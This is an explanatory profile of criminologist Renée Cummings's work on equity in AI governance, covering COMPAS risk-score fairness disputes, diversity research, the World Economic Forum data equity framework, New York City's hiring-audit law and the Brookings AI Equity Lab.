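# Renée Cummings on equity, inclusion and diversity in AI governance

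## Criminal risk scores and the case for diverse oversight, 2016 to 2022

Renée Cummings, a criminologist and data ethicist at the University of Virginia, argues that people from more varied backgrounds and disciplines should build and oversee artificial intelligence (AI), and that anyone an automated system judges should be able to contest the result. Her work combines AI governance with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). AI governance covers the laws, institutions and internal checks that steer how organizations build and use AI. DEI covers policies meant to widen who takes part in an institution and to make its treatment of different groups fair. She came to both subjects through risk assessment tools, software that produces a score estimating how likely a person is to reoffend. US courts and prison authorities use these scores in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole.

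Cummings grew up in Trinidad and Tobago and moved to the United States at 23. She began as a journalist and broadcaster, as she recalled in 2021 on Pondering AI's *Humanity in AI with Renée Cummings*, then trained in substance abuse therapy and worked with people in treatment instead of prison. That work led her to study criminology at John Jay College in New York, and she went on to train police officers and magistrates, mostly in how to reduce homicide and gang violence. According to John Jay College's *Alumna Renée Cummings ’06 Advances Social Justice*, she kept seeing the phrase "algorithmic decision-making system" in research reports, looked into it, and found that it referred to tools that helped decide who got parole. In October 2020, the School of Data Science at the University of Virginia appointed her as its first "data activist in residence," according to the university's *Promoting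 the Public Good*. She describes a data activist as "the conscience of the data scientist."

### How a risk score works, and who can see inside it

To build a risk assessment tool, a developer searches past cases with known outcomes for facts about each person that correlated with reoffending, such as age or the number of earlier offenses, and gives each fact a weight. Staff then fill in a questionnaire for each new defendant, and the software combines the weighted answers into a score. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained* notes that some private companies keep the weights secret, even though anyone can read the questionnaires and training manuals.

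The public argument centers on COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool from the company Northpointe. It scores each defendant from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low," 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high."

Cummings's first complaint about such tools, she told Pondering AI, was that they "weren't transparent" and were "really frustrating due process." Due process is the right to fair procedure before the state takes away liberty or property, including the chance to challenge the evidence. A defendant's lawyer can question a hostile witness about what they saw and whether they are credible. If a tool gives the defendant a score of 8, the lawyer can correct a wrong answer on the questionnaire, but can't find out why the client's age counted for as much as it did, because nobody in the courtroom has the tool's weights.

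Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes a July 2016 case in which a parole board refused to release a prisoner named Rodríguez, citing as a significant concern his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct." Trade secret law lets a company keep its formula hidden for as long as it can, whereas a patent expires after twenty years. In Carnegie Council's *Artificial Intelligence, Justice, & the Rule of Law* (2021), Cummings described this as a conflict between proprietary rights and civil and human rights. Her remedy, she told John Jay College, is for each system to produce a report giving the reason for its decision and the variables behind it.

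In the best-known ruling on the point, however, Wisconsin's Supreme Court held in 2016 that a judge may consider a COMPAS score if the judge knows its limitations. The sentencing judge had refused Eric Loomis probation, citing among other things the risk assessment tools, which suggested an "extremely high risk to re-offend." Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* recounts the appeal, in which Loomis argued that the secrecy of COMPAS stopped him from challenging its scientific validity. The court knew that Northpointe treats COMPAS as a trade secret, as a passage quoted in the law journal article *Layered Opacity* (2022) shows. Part of its reasoning, Nishi points out in *Privatizing Sentencing* (2019), was that the sentencing judge had no more information about the tool than Loomis did. That answers the worry that one side holds evidence the other can't see, but not Cummings's worry that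 the judge couldn't examine the weights either.

### COMPAS and two meanings of "fair"

Secrecy is less of an obstacle to testing a tool from outside, because a researcher who has the scores and the later arrest records can compare them without reading any code. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, did this in 2016 and described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to criminal records running to April 2016. (In a random sample of 400 matches, 3.75% were wrong.) They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a medium or high score as a prediction of it.

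They then calculated two error rates for the 7,214 people with two full years of records. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders marked as high risk. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders marked as low risk. The table gives ProPublica's results, with reoffending rates calculated from its counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
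| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. With prior crimes, age, gender and later reoffending held constant, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

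Northpointe, later renamed equivant, reanalyzed the same data and "unequivocally" rejected the charge of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. Its case rests on the last row of the table. A judge who sees a medium or high score can infer roughly the same chance of rearrest, about six in ten, whatever the defendant's race. Statisticians call this predictive parity. ProPublica answered that things look very different to defendants, especially those the tool wrongly classed as future criminals.

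Both sides calculated correctly, and a made-up example shows how this is possible. Take two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 will reoffend, and in group B, 20 will. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. By Northpointe's standard, the tool treats the groups identically.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
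| Reoffenders the tool flags (60%) | 30 | 12 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% |

An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged, even though no one wrote a rule about groups and no one need have made a mistake. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people in it. Because 60% of flags are correct in both groups, more flags mean more wrong flags, and those fall on a smaller pool of people who would not have reoffended.

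Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general proof. Write p for the share of a group that reoffends (its base rate), PPV for the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the example, the second and third terms multiply to 0.4 for both groups. The first term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so their false positive rates are 40% and 10%. If two groups differ in p but have the same PPV, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal unless the tool makes no errors. A designer could lower group A's false positive rate to 10%, matching group B's, while keeping the PPV at 60%, but the tool would then catch only 15% of group A's reoffenders instead of 60%.

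Some critics said ProPublica had set its cutoff too low by counting medium scores, but Chouldechova found that a large imbalance persists at the higher cutoff they preferred. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the reporters built their two-year dataset in a way that inflated the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%, when a corrected cutoff gives 36.2%. The error affects the first and last rows of the table above but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, which were ProPublica's finding.

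Cummings told the Carnegie Council in 2021 that algorithms in the justice system were "overestimating risks." This was true of COMPAS in the sense that it too often gave high scores to Black defendants who did not reoffend. But Black defendants with high scores reoffended slightly more often than white defendants with high scores, so a high score did not overstate Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'.

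### Her argument for diversity

Cummings's argument has some force here because the formula takes the base rate, p, as given. ProPublica had records of arrests in Broward County, but not of who committed crimes. If police patrol one neighborhood more heavily than another, the same conduct produces more arrests there, which raises the base rate for its residents. In a 2013 study of a different risk score, which ProPublica cites, Canadian researchers also raised the possibility that bias within the US justice system may distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. The COMPAS data can't show how much of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from this distortion.

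In two long interviews in 2021, Cummings built her case from the data behind these tools. She told the Carnegie Council that developers are building "new technologies with old data sets," which record decades of unequal policing. In her account, the tools then use poverty, social exclusion and isolation as "data points for risk," and the police return to the people they were already arresting, only "earlier and at a different street corner." On a Brookings Institution podcast in 2022, she described this as "Blackness as a data point for risk," a phrase quoted in Biometric Update's *AI bias poorly understood, activists warn*. A tool can do this without any field for race if a permitted variable stands in for a protected one, which lawyers call proxy discrimination.

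The record of predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved, gives this first step decent support. In WHYY's *Biased Intelligence*, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten describes the loop in which police data show where officers have been, the software sends them back, and they find more crime because they are there to see it. The lawyer Rashida Richardson, who studied 13 US cities that used such systems, describes a Chicago list that scored people on their chance of committing or suffering violence. Being the victim of a shooting could put a person on the list. More than half of the city's young Black men were on it, and Chicago dropped the program after its inspector general concluded that it had probably led to more illegal stops.

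Cummings attributes the developers' failure to see this coming to a "design monoculture," which she told Pondering AI comes from "a particular mindset and a particular kind of thinking." People who have never had trouble with the police take an arrest record for a record of crime. Her main example is facial recognition. She told the Carnegie Council that if its makers had begun with a serious conversation about police violence and systemic racism, they would not have built a technology that "pretended that those things did not exist." The harm she has in mind is wrongful arrest. WHYY reported the case of Nijeer Parks, a Black man from New Jersey who spent ten days in jail in 2019 after software matched him to a photo of a shoplifter several inches taller. A US government study that year found that some systems misidentified Black and Asian faces up to 100 times as often as other faces, though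 Felten adds that the products varied a great deal.

That variation slightly weakens her example. If some vendors had a much smaller problem than others, then something they did worked. It may have been a more varied team or a better set of photographs, and the example alone doesn't show which.

Cummings said on Pondering AI that developers will get things wrong and may need people who don't look, sound or think as they do to correct the mistakes. "By having that measure of diversity, what we are creating are checks and balances." She means more than demographic variety. She wants social scientists and humanities scholars on design teams, and she wants the people a system affects to have a voice early, in what she calls "intellectual confrontation." She still thinks AI has "a major role to play" in criminal justice. One use she favors is an early-warning system that spots police officers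 who are departing from accepted practice.

Cummings recommends that organizations use two kinds of review. A risk-based review covers what could go wrong and how to make it less likely, while a rights-based review covers what the organization owes the people affected, such as an explanation or a way to hold someone accountable. A risk review alone can pass a tool like the one in the worked example because its errors are known and the business can tolerate their number, even though the people it wrongly flagged still have a complaint. Cummings also bluntly criticizes companies that adopt the vocabulary of ethics without changing their products, which she calls "ethics washing" and "window dressing with ethicists." She told the Carnegie Council that the firms with the "prettiest guidelines" are sometimes the worst offenders. Her own remedy can fail in the same way, since a company can appoint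 a diverse panel and then ignore it.

### Does diversity work as a check?

A diverse team can't remove the conflict between the two kinds of fairness. Chouldechova's formula has no term for who wrote the software. With the base rates and accuracy in the example above, group A's false positive rate is 40% no matter who is on the team.

A separate claim, that a more diverse group of programmers would write less biased code, can be tested by experiment. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) did this with about 400 machine learning engineers, most of them from a university bootcamp and the rest freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict the math scores of 20,000 people from the kind of information found on a job application. The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first got training data with realistic gaps in who was included,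 and the second got data without the gaps. The third got the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the fourth got both of these plus a plain-language paper on how to correct for the gaps. The researchers knew everyone's true score, so they could measure bias directly. They also tested each program on pairs of candidates who differed only in gender.

Flawed data caused most of the bias. Female engineers, minority engineers and engineers who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias did no better than the rest. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. The technical paper helped those who understood it, but most engineers did not follow its advice.

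This result counts against part of Cummings's argument. She told Pondering AI that the field must work on "de-biasing the data and de-biasing the mind," but in this experiment the first helped and the second mostly didn't. Combining men's and women's predictions did help. Two men's errors tended to run in the same direction, so averaging their predictions compounded the mistake, while averaging a man's with a woman's canceled some of it out. Cowgill and colleagues could not find this gain in any one group's code, so the finding is closer to "checks and balances" than to the idea that some programmers are fairer.

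The experiment also gave the engineers no chance to tell colleagues that the data were bad, which is what Cummings cares about most. They worked alone on data they were given. Only about 5% of them were Black or Latino, so the experiment is weak evidence about race in particular.

In *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 people on four AI projects at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. The interviewees said diversity helped in six ways, including spotting bias, bringing empathy to the work and acting as a safeguard. Cummings would predict these answers, but they are also what people at a company that agreed to be studied on this subject might be expected to say. De Souza Santos and colleagues did not measure whether the resulting software was any less biased, or compare these teams with uniform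 ones. The interviews therefore make her mechanism plausible but can't be used to estimate how large its effect is.

In at least one case, early doubts changed a design. Robert Cheetham, founder of the Philadelphia firm Azavea, told WHYY that when his team built a crime-forecasting product called HunchLab, it decided not to score individuals and not to use arrest data, because arrests measure what the police do. The team also gave up machine learning because it couldn't explain the results to the public. These are the choices Cummings wants developers to make, but Cheetham attributed them to the firm's social mission and didn't mention the makeup of the team. Richardson doubts that even this sort of care can make crime prediction equitable with the data now available.

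The case for diverse oversight is strongest when deciding how many people a court may wrongly hold in order to catch one more who would reoffend, because arithmetic can't settle which error is worse. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, a range wide enough to justify very different cutoffs. Most justice systems never state a figure. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) found that the reports agencies use to validate their tools mostly give overall accuracy, and that one, on a youth assessment in Hennepin County, Minnesota, does not mention false positives or false negatives. An overseer who had been jailed because of a wrong score would probably ask about them.

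In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues came close to testing whether such a person really judges differently. They asked 329 Americans whether it was fair for a bail algorithm modeled on COMPAS to use each of eight facts, including age, race and juvenile record. They did not ask about error rates, so applying their result to this question is an inference. Answers differed clearly by respondents' politics and by whether they had personal experience close to the decision, such as attending a bail hearing. People on the left rated the use of these facts as less fair across the board, although left and right ranked them in the same order. Race and gender seem to matter less. An earlier study they discuss checked 4,536 possible links between fairness judgments and race, gender or education, and found 21.

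In choosing members of an oversight board, the survey supports Cummings's advice to include people who think differently more than her advice to include people who look different. A board mixed by race and gender would still lack both of the differences that mattered in the survey if its members agreed on politics and none had ever sat through a bail hearing.

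## The World Economic Forum's data equity framework and its call for audits, 2023 to 2024

From 2023 Cummings also worked on biased data as a member of the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Data Equity. The Forum, a Swiss organization best known for its annual meeting in Davos, set up the council that year as generative AI (software that produces new text, images and other media) spread through business. JoAnn Stonier of Mastercard and Lauren Woodman, chief executive of the nonprofit DataKind, chaired the council.

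Cummings is listed as a contributor and ordinary council member in three World Economic Forum council papers: *Data Equity* (2023), *Defining Data Equity* (2024) and *Advancing Data Equity* (2024). The list in *Advancing Data Equity* has 20 names, including people from Palantir, Salesforce, the Saudi Data and AI Authority and the Digital Rights Foundation. The council did not credit any passage to a particular member, so its recommendations can be attributed to Cummings only where she repeated them in her own name.

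### From four kinds of equity to ten characteristics

In the October 2023 paper, the council took four kinds of data equity from the academic literature. Representation equity concerns whether historically marginalized groups are visible in the data. Feature equity concerns whether the data include attributes such as race, gender and income. Without these, it is hard to check whether a system treats groups differently. Access equity concerns who can access and understand the data and tools. Outcome equity concerns whether the results are fair. The council acknowledged that collecting data on more people may also mean more surveillance.

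The same paper contains the council's broadest call for audits. An algorithm audit is a structured check of an automated system's data, workings or results, by its maker or by outsiders. The council wanted AI developers to audit their models before launch and continuously afterwards, and to make independent audits possible. It wanted policy-makers to write rules that include audits and to create a body that would help enforce them. It conceded that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, are harder to audit than older systems because they are larger and more complex.

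In June 2024 the council defined data equity as a "shared responsibility for fair data practices" that promote human rights, opportunity and dignity. The definition covers everything from collecting data to applying the results, and the council wanted to shift attention from what "data is" to what "data does." It also listed "data value equity" as a separate kind of equity, which concerns whether the people who supplied the data share in the benefits, an issue the 2023 paper had already raised. The definition is weak because the responsibility is "shared," but it doesn't specify who owes a remedy to someone harmed by a system.

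The September 2024 paper turned the definition into ten characteristics, each with questions for an organization to ask itself. The table gives one shortened question for each characteristic.

| Group | Characteristic | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sensitivity | What harm could result from using the data? |
| Data | Accessibility | Do the people described know about the data and take part in collecting them? |
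| Purpose | Trust | How clearly can the organization explain its data processes and decisions? |
| Purpose | Value | Who benefits, and how do they divide the benefits? |
| Purpose | Originality | Can anyone trace where the data came from? |
| Purpose | Application | Do the data suit the purpose? |
| People | Relationship | Who has the right to use the data? |
| People | Expertise | How well does the team represent different groups, and has it had DEI training? |
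| People | Accountability | Who has the power to decide what happens to the data? |
| People | Responsibility | Which laws and standards apply? |

Cummings's argument for diverse oversight fits the council's recommendations on expertise, which include diverse teams throughout a project and a role for affected communities in assessing the results. She has also raised the question about origins, telling a Fortune design conference in December 2024 that people making responsible AI should ask "Where did this data come from?" (Ganglani, 2024, *Data activist Renée Cummings says there’s an important question to ask*).

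The three groups come from Te Mana o te Raraunga, a model of Māori data sovereignty, which means a people's authority over data about them. The model describes how traditional knowledge-keepers decide whether to share what they know, based on the nature of the knowledge, how it would be used, and who wants to use it. The council turned these considerations into data, purpose and people. Council member Maui Hudson of the University of Waikato was lead author of the 2017 work the council cites for the model. The same model informed New Zealand's existing ethics framework for giving access to linked government data.

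A knowledge-keeper who dislikes the answers can refuse to share, whereas the people asking the questions in a company often already hold the data and want to use it. The council partly addressed this difference by recommending that communities approve outputs and that Indigenous peoples give free, prior and informed consent, but its framework has no means of enforcing a refusal.

The council also sorted its questions by stage. At the input stage, an organization asks why it is collecting the data and whether the data represent everyone the system will affect. At the process stage, it asks whether it is using the data for their original purpose, why it deleted any "outliers," and whether the people affected helped set the algorithm's assumptions. At the output stage, it asks who can see the results, who benefits, and how it would learn that the system had harmed someone, for instance by marking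 them "high-risk." The council emphasized the input stage most, because faults introduced there are hard to remove later.

### The health-care algorithm

One of the paper's six case studies concerns a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients for a program that gives people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th.

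Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared these scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

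The council worked this case through its three stages.

- **Input:** Past spending reflects racial disparities, and other variables can stand in for race. The council recommended collecting direct measures of health and auditing the input variables for proxy discrimination.
- **Process:** Predicted cost stood in for need. The council recommended transparency about data collection and scoring.
- **Output:** Doctors corrected only part of the bias. The council recommended regular audits of patient outcomes by race, and giving clinicians the power to flag doubtful predictions.

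The fix that worked was a change at the process stage rather than greater transparency. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to change what the algorithm predicted, from cost alone to an index combining cost and health. The kinds of input variables stayed the same and still excluded race. In the manufacturer's data on 3.7 million patients, Black patients originally had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new target cut that excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. An auditor looking for proxies among the inputs could have missed this fix, and one who checked the predictions against actual costs would have passed the original algorithm.

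Relying on clinicians looks less promising. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Enrolling patients at random within each score band would have made that share 18.3%, so the doctors' judgment had barely changed it. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

The council misreported the study's best-known numbers. It wrote that addressing the bias could increase Black patients' "access to care from 17.7% to 46.5%," which sounds as if fewer than one in five Black patients had access to care. The percentages are in fact the Black share of the patients whom the algorithm automatically selected. Out of every 1,000 such patients, 177 were Black, and in a simulation without the bias 465 would have been. (The study's abstract words this loosely too, which may explain the mistake.)

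The 46.5% figure came from a simulation rather than an actual correction. The researchers swapped healthier white patients just above the cutoff for sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. They used the patients' real later health, which an algorithm doesn't have when it makes a prediction. When they trained new algorithms, predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, from 14.1% to 26.7%.

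The same mechanism is behind criminal risk scores, which use arrests as a proxy for crimes. The fix is much harder in the courts because nobody has a full record of who committed crimes, whereas hospitals had a better measure in their own records.

### What the council and Cummings recommended

The September 2024 paper gives each kind of organization its own list. These are the main items.

| Who | What the council recommended |
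|---|---|
| Companies | Make models traceable, use diverse red teams, enable user feedback and audits of people's data, assess ethical impact, benchmark against equitable datasets, set up transparent and inclusive audits |
| Academics and technical experts | Develop measurement frameworks and shared terms, credit contributors, provide training |
| Governments | Run supervised trials under relaxed rules, recognize Indigenous data sovereignty, harmonize standards, assess privacy, fund training |
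| National statistical offices | Assess data needs, make data easy for communities to find and read, obtain community permission openly |
| Civil society groups | Explain what AI can and can't do, build relationships with vulnerable groups, assess ethical impact |
| General public | Take part in community education, encourage transparency and privacy assessments |
| Communities | Contribute to assessments of data needs, promote Indigenous and minority groups' approval of outputs |

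The council's call for audits weakened between the 2023 and 2024 papers. In 2023, it called for independent auditors and for regulation that included audits. The 2024 list for governments doesn't include audits, and the list for companies doesn't mention independence.

In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, Cummings named five of the council's ten items for companies, introducing them with "in our framework we recommend": traceability, diverse red teams, user feedback and audit, ethical impact assessments, and inclusive auditing. The interview is undated, but her advice follows the wording of the September 2024 paper so closely that she probably gave it that month or later.

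She also changed the council's wording from auditing "people's data" to auditing "data and algorithms." Her version goes further toward due process, since it would let people challenge an algorithm's weights as well as errors in their own records. She added "diverse, equitable and inclusive field testing" to the impact assessments. The items she left out include benchmarking against equitable datasets, the one of the ten that comes closest to a test a company could measurably fail.

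Cummings appealed largely to companies' self-interest, telling The Innovator that those who ignore equity risk legal, financial and reputational damage. This is a sensible argument to make to executives, but it works only if someone is likely to find the problem. The health-care algorithm's maker learned of the algorithm's bias from outside researchers who had unusual access to its inputs, predictions and target.

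### New York City's audit law as a test

When The Innovator asked how companies could safely screen job applicants with AI, Cummings gave companies questions to consider, including "Are our hiring practices fair?" The council's framework takes a similar approach. The council calls it a "framework for inquiry," and it is voluntary and sets no pass mark. A company could therefore truthfully say it had used the framework even if it found that all its answers were bad and changed nothing.

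New York City's Local Law 144 is stricter because it makes audits compulsory. It passed in December 2021, almost two years before the council's first paper, and took effect in July 2023. Cummings did not propose the law, and it lacks much of what she wants from an audit, so it is a test of compulsory audits in general rather than of her proposals.

The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an employer using such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses and tell candidates about requesting an alternative process. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

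The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

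Adding a threshold wouldn't be enough, because an impact ratio doesn't account for who should have been selected. For example, the figures in Obermeyer and colleagues' study imply that the health-care algorithm automatically selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients in a year, which gives white patients an impact ratio of 0.63. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have concluded that the algorithm disadvantaged white patients. The council's question about whether data suit their purpose would have been a much better guide if someone had been required to answer it.

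The audits also cover only race and sex. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that found industry lobbying helped exclude other characteristics, such as age and disability. They also describe concerns that auditors will choose the data or models that give the best-looking numbers, and that they will serve the interests of the companies that pay them.

Missing data make the ratios still less reliable. Suppose that in the hiring example another 30 applicants had not stated their sex, and 3 of them advanced. If all 30 were women, the women's impact ratio would be 0.66 instead of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule.

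Few employers have published audit reports or candidate notices. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, found 13 of each. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and, by November 2024, had 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report put the share using applicant tracking software above 98%. Not all of that software falls under the law, and the employer decides whether its own tool does. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is breaking the law or has decided that the law doesn't apply, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

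In the reports that were found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring software is fair, because an employer with a bad ratio has a strong incentive to conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool.

The city did little to find out. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, and in June 2025 its commissioner said it had not received a significant number. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she told the city council that her agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had been given no new resources. That December, New York's State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper. When the Comptroller's staff placed test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies'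 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement. If the department puts some of that effort into enforcing Local Law 144, more employers will probably publish audits, but the law will still require only impact ratios.

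## The Brookings AI Equity Lab and her other advisory work, 2023 to 2026

While she was on the Forum's council, Cummings also helped set up the AI Equity Lab at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Nicol Turner Lee, a sociologist who directs Brookings' Center for Technology Innovation, founded the Lab. She presented it in December 2023 at a Brookings discussion among Black women who are experts in AI. One slide from the discussion, published by Brookings (2023), credits Cummings with the point that training data are "explicitly and implicitly biased and pre-determined."

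Brookings has described Cummings's role in three ways. On the Lab's page, Brookings describes the Lab as "created and led" by Turner Lee, with "key advisement" by Cummings. The launch article, Brookings' *Introducing the AI Equity Lab and the path toward more inclusive tech* (2024), lists the two women as co-directors, and All Tech Is Human's *Renée Cummings* also gives her that title. In a December 2024 talk, transcribed in Brookings' *Why an Equity Lens Is Critical in the Design and Deployment* (2024), Turner Lee called Cummings "my co-chair" and said the two of them had put the Lab together. Turner Lee seems to run the Lab day to day, since she moderates its events and writes or co-writes most of its known papers.

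### How the Lab works

The Lab runs expert workshops, publishes research and plans a directory of overlooked experts. Each workshop starts from a sector, such as health care, because Turner Lee reasons that the sector and its problems existed before the AI. The launch article announced workshops in six areas: criminal justice, education, employment, health care, housing and voting rights. By December 2024, Turner Lee said, the Lab had convened experts in criminal justice, education, health care and journalism. Her list did not include housing, voting rights or employment, where Cummings had advice on hiring.

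Turner Lee put the number of experts at more than 100, while Brookings put it at more than 60 on its page for the same event. The education workshop alone drew about 70 people, so the lower figure probably leaves out many who came for a single day.

The health care group's method is the best documented. *Health and AI* (Turner Lee, Simmons and Crawford, 2025) explains that 14 experts met online four times in September and October 2024. They discussed AI's effects on health equity first, then governance, infrastructure, and who needs to be involved. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This makes frank discussion easier, since a drug company's head of health equity could admit a problem without embarrassing her employer. The group did not aim for consensus, and some members may not support some of the recommendations.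 A legislator reading the paper can't tell which members support which recommendations.

Cummings was a member of this group but not an author of its paper. The other members included a bioethicist, a gastroenterologist, and executives from a telehealth company and a Hispanic health foundation. They came from many professions, but nearly all held senior posts or taught at universities. The Lab says it wants solutions that reflect the "lived experiences" of the people affected, and the member closest to that description was the head of a national patient advocacy foundation. Michael Crawford of Howard University, who moderated the group, recalled a patient asking him to speak up for people like him in rooms the patient would never be in. The difference between speaking for patients and including them may matter, because direct experience was one of the things that changed people's judgments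 in the bail survey described earlier.

### What the Lab has published

The health group made seven broad recommendations. It wanted better infrastructure for medical AI, more AI education for patients and clinicians, and representation of patients from different backgrounds and regions throughout design. It also called for checks on training data, openness about a model's limits, more research and stronger governance.

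Turner Lee and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, the clips that measure oxygen in the blood. These devices overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, so a dangerously low level can look safe. Researchers have known this for decades, yet the devices are still on sale, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is only now revising its standards. More research and awareness would not have solved this problem, which needed a regulator willing to act on what was already known.

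Brookings' *Journalism needs better representation to counter AI* (2024) came out of a July 2024 workshop. MediaPost attributes it to Turner Lee and Courtney Radsch, who directs the Center for Journalism and Liberty. They cite a 2022 survey in which people of color made up 42% of laid-off journalists but only 17% of the workforce, and they worry that newsrooms will use AI to replace still more journalists of color. They recommend shared standards for when AI counts as a reliable source, a common style guide, training for small newsrooms, and human review.

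Turner Lee and Radsch's most practical idea is that AI companies should credit and pay for collections like that of the Afro, a Black newspaper in Baltimore. The Afro began working with Google in 2011 to digitize its archive, which now holds more than a million items. Radsch told the audience at Brookings about a possible collective of Black newspapers that would offer AI systems access to their archives. The collective could bargain by withholding access, at least where no company has already copied the material. The paper also warns newsrooms about depending on Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Brookings disclosed that all four companies give it money.

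In February 2026 the Lab turned to Native American governments. *Avoiding the next digital divide* (Gray, Satterfield and colleagues, 2026) draws on a one-day conference in Arizona with 200 attendees, 84% of whom already used AI in some way. One panelist described a fluent Navajo speaker who tested ChatGPT and found that it presented made-up words as real Navajo. Gray and colleagues advise Tribal Nations to take stock of their data first and decide what is too sensitive to put into a model. This advice is more likely to be enforced than the rest of the Lab's work, because Tribal Nations are governments and can write it into their own laws. Unlike the communities in the Forum's framework, they can also enforce a refusal to share data, at least within their own jurisdiction.

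Criminal justice is the obvious place for Cummings to contribute, but the Lab's record there is thin. In December 2024 Turner Lee introduced the civil rights lawyer Damon Hewitt as a member of the Lab's criminal justice working group. Three months later, the health paper described a criminal justice convening as still to come. In April 2026 Brookings published *States can—and should—regulate AI in criminal justice* (Bains, Chohlas-Wood and Kinsey, 2026), but Cummings did not write it and it may not be the Lab's work. She isn't an author of the journalism, health or Tribal papers either. In September 2026, the newest items on the Lab's front page dated from November 2025 to February 2026, and none was by her.

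### The Hidden Figures Repository

Turner Lee got the idea for the directory after a year in which she testified to Congress or sat on commissions at least nine times. She concluded that she could not be the only person doing this work. Officials and journalists kept calling the same few experts, and she wanted to help them find others. The name comes from the book about the Black women mathematicians whose calculations helped put John Glenn into orbit and who were little known until they were very old or dead.

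The repository was promised in the launch article in February 2024, and Turner Lee was still describing it as a future project that December. The closest thing Brookings seems to have published is *Recognizing the (un)Hidden Figures in AI* (2025), which lists 37 women, including Cummings and Turner Lee, with a short paragraph on each. Brookings called the list a first effort, so a searchable directory may still follow.

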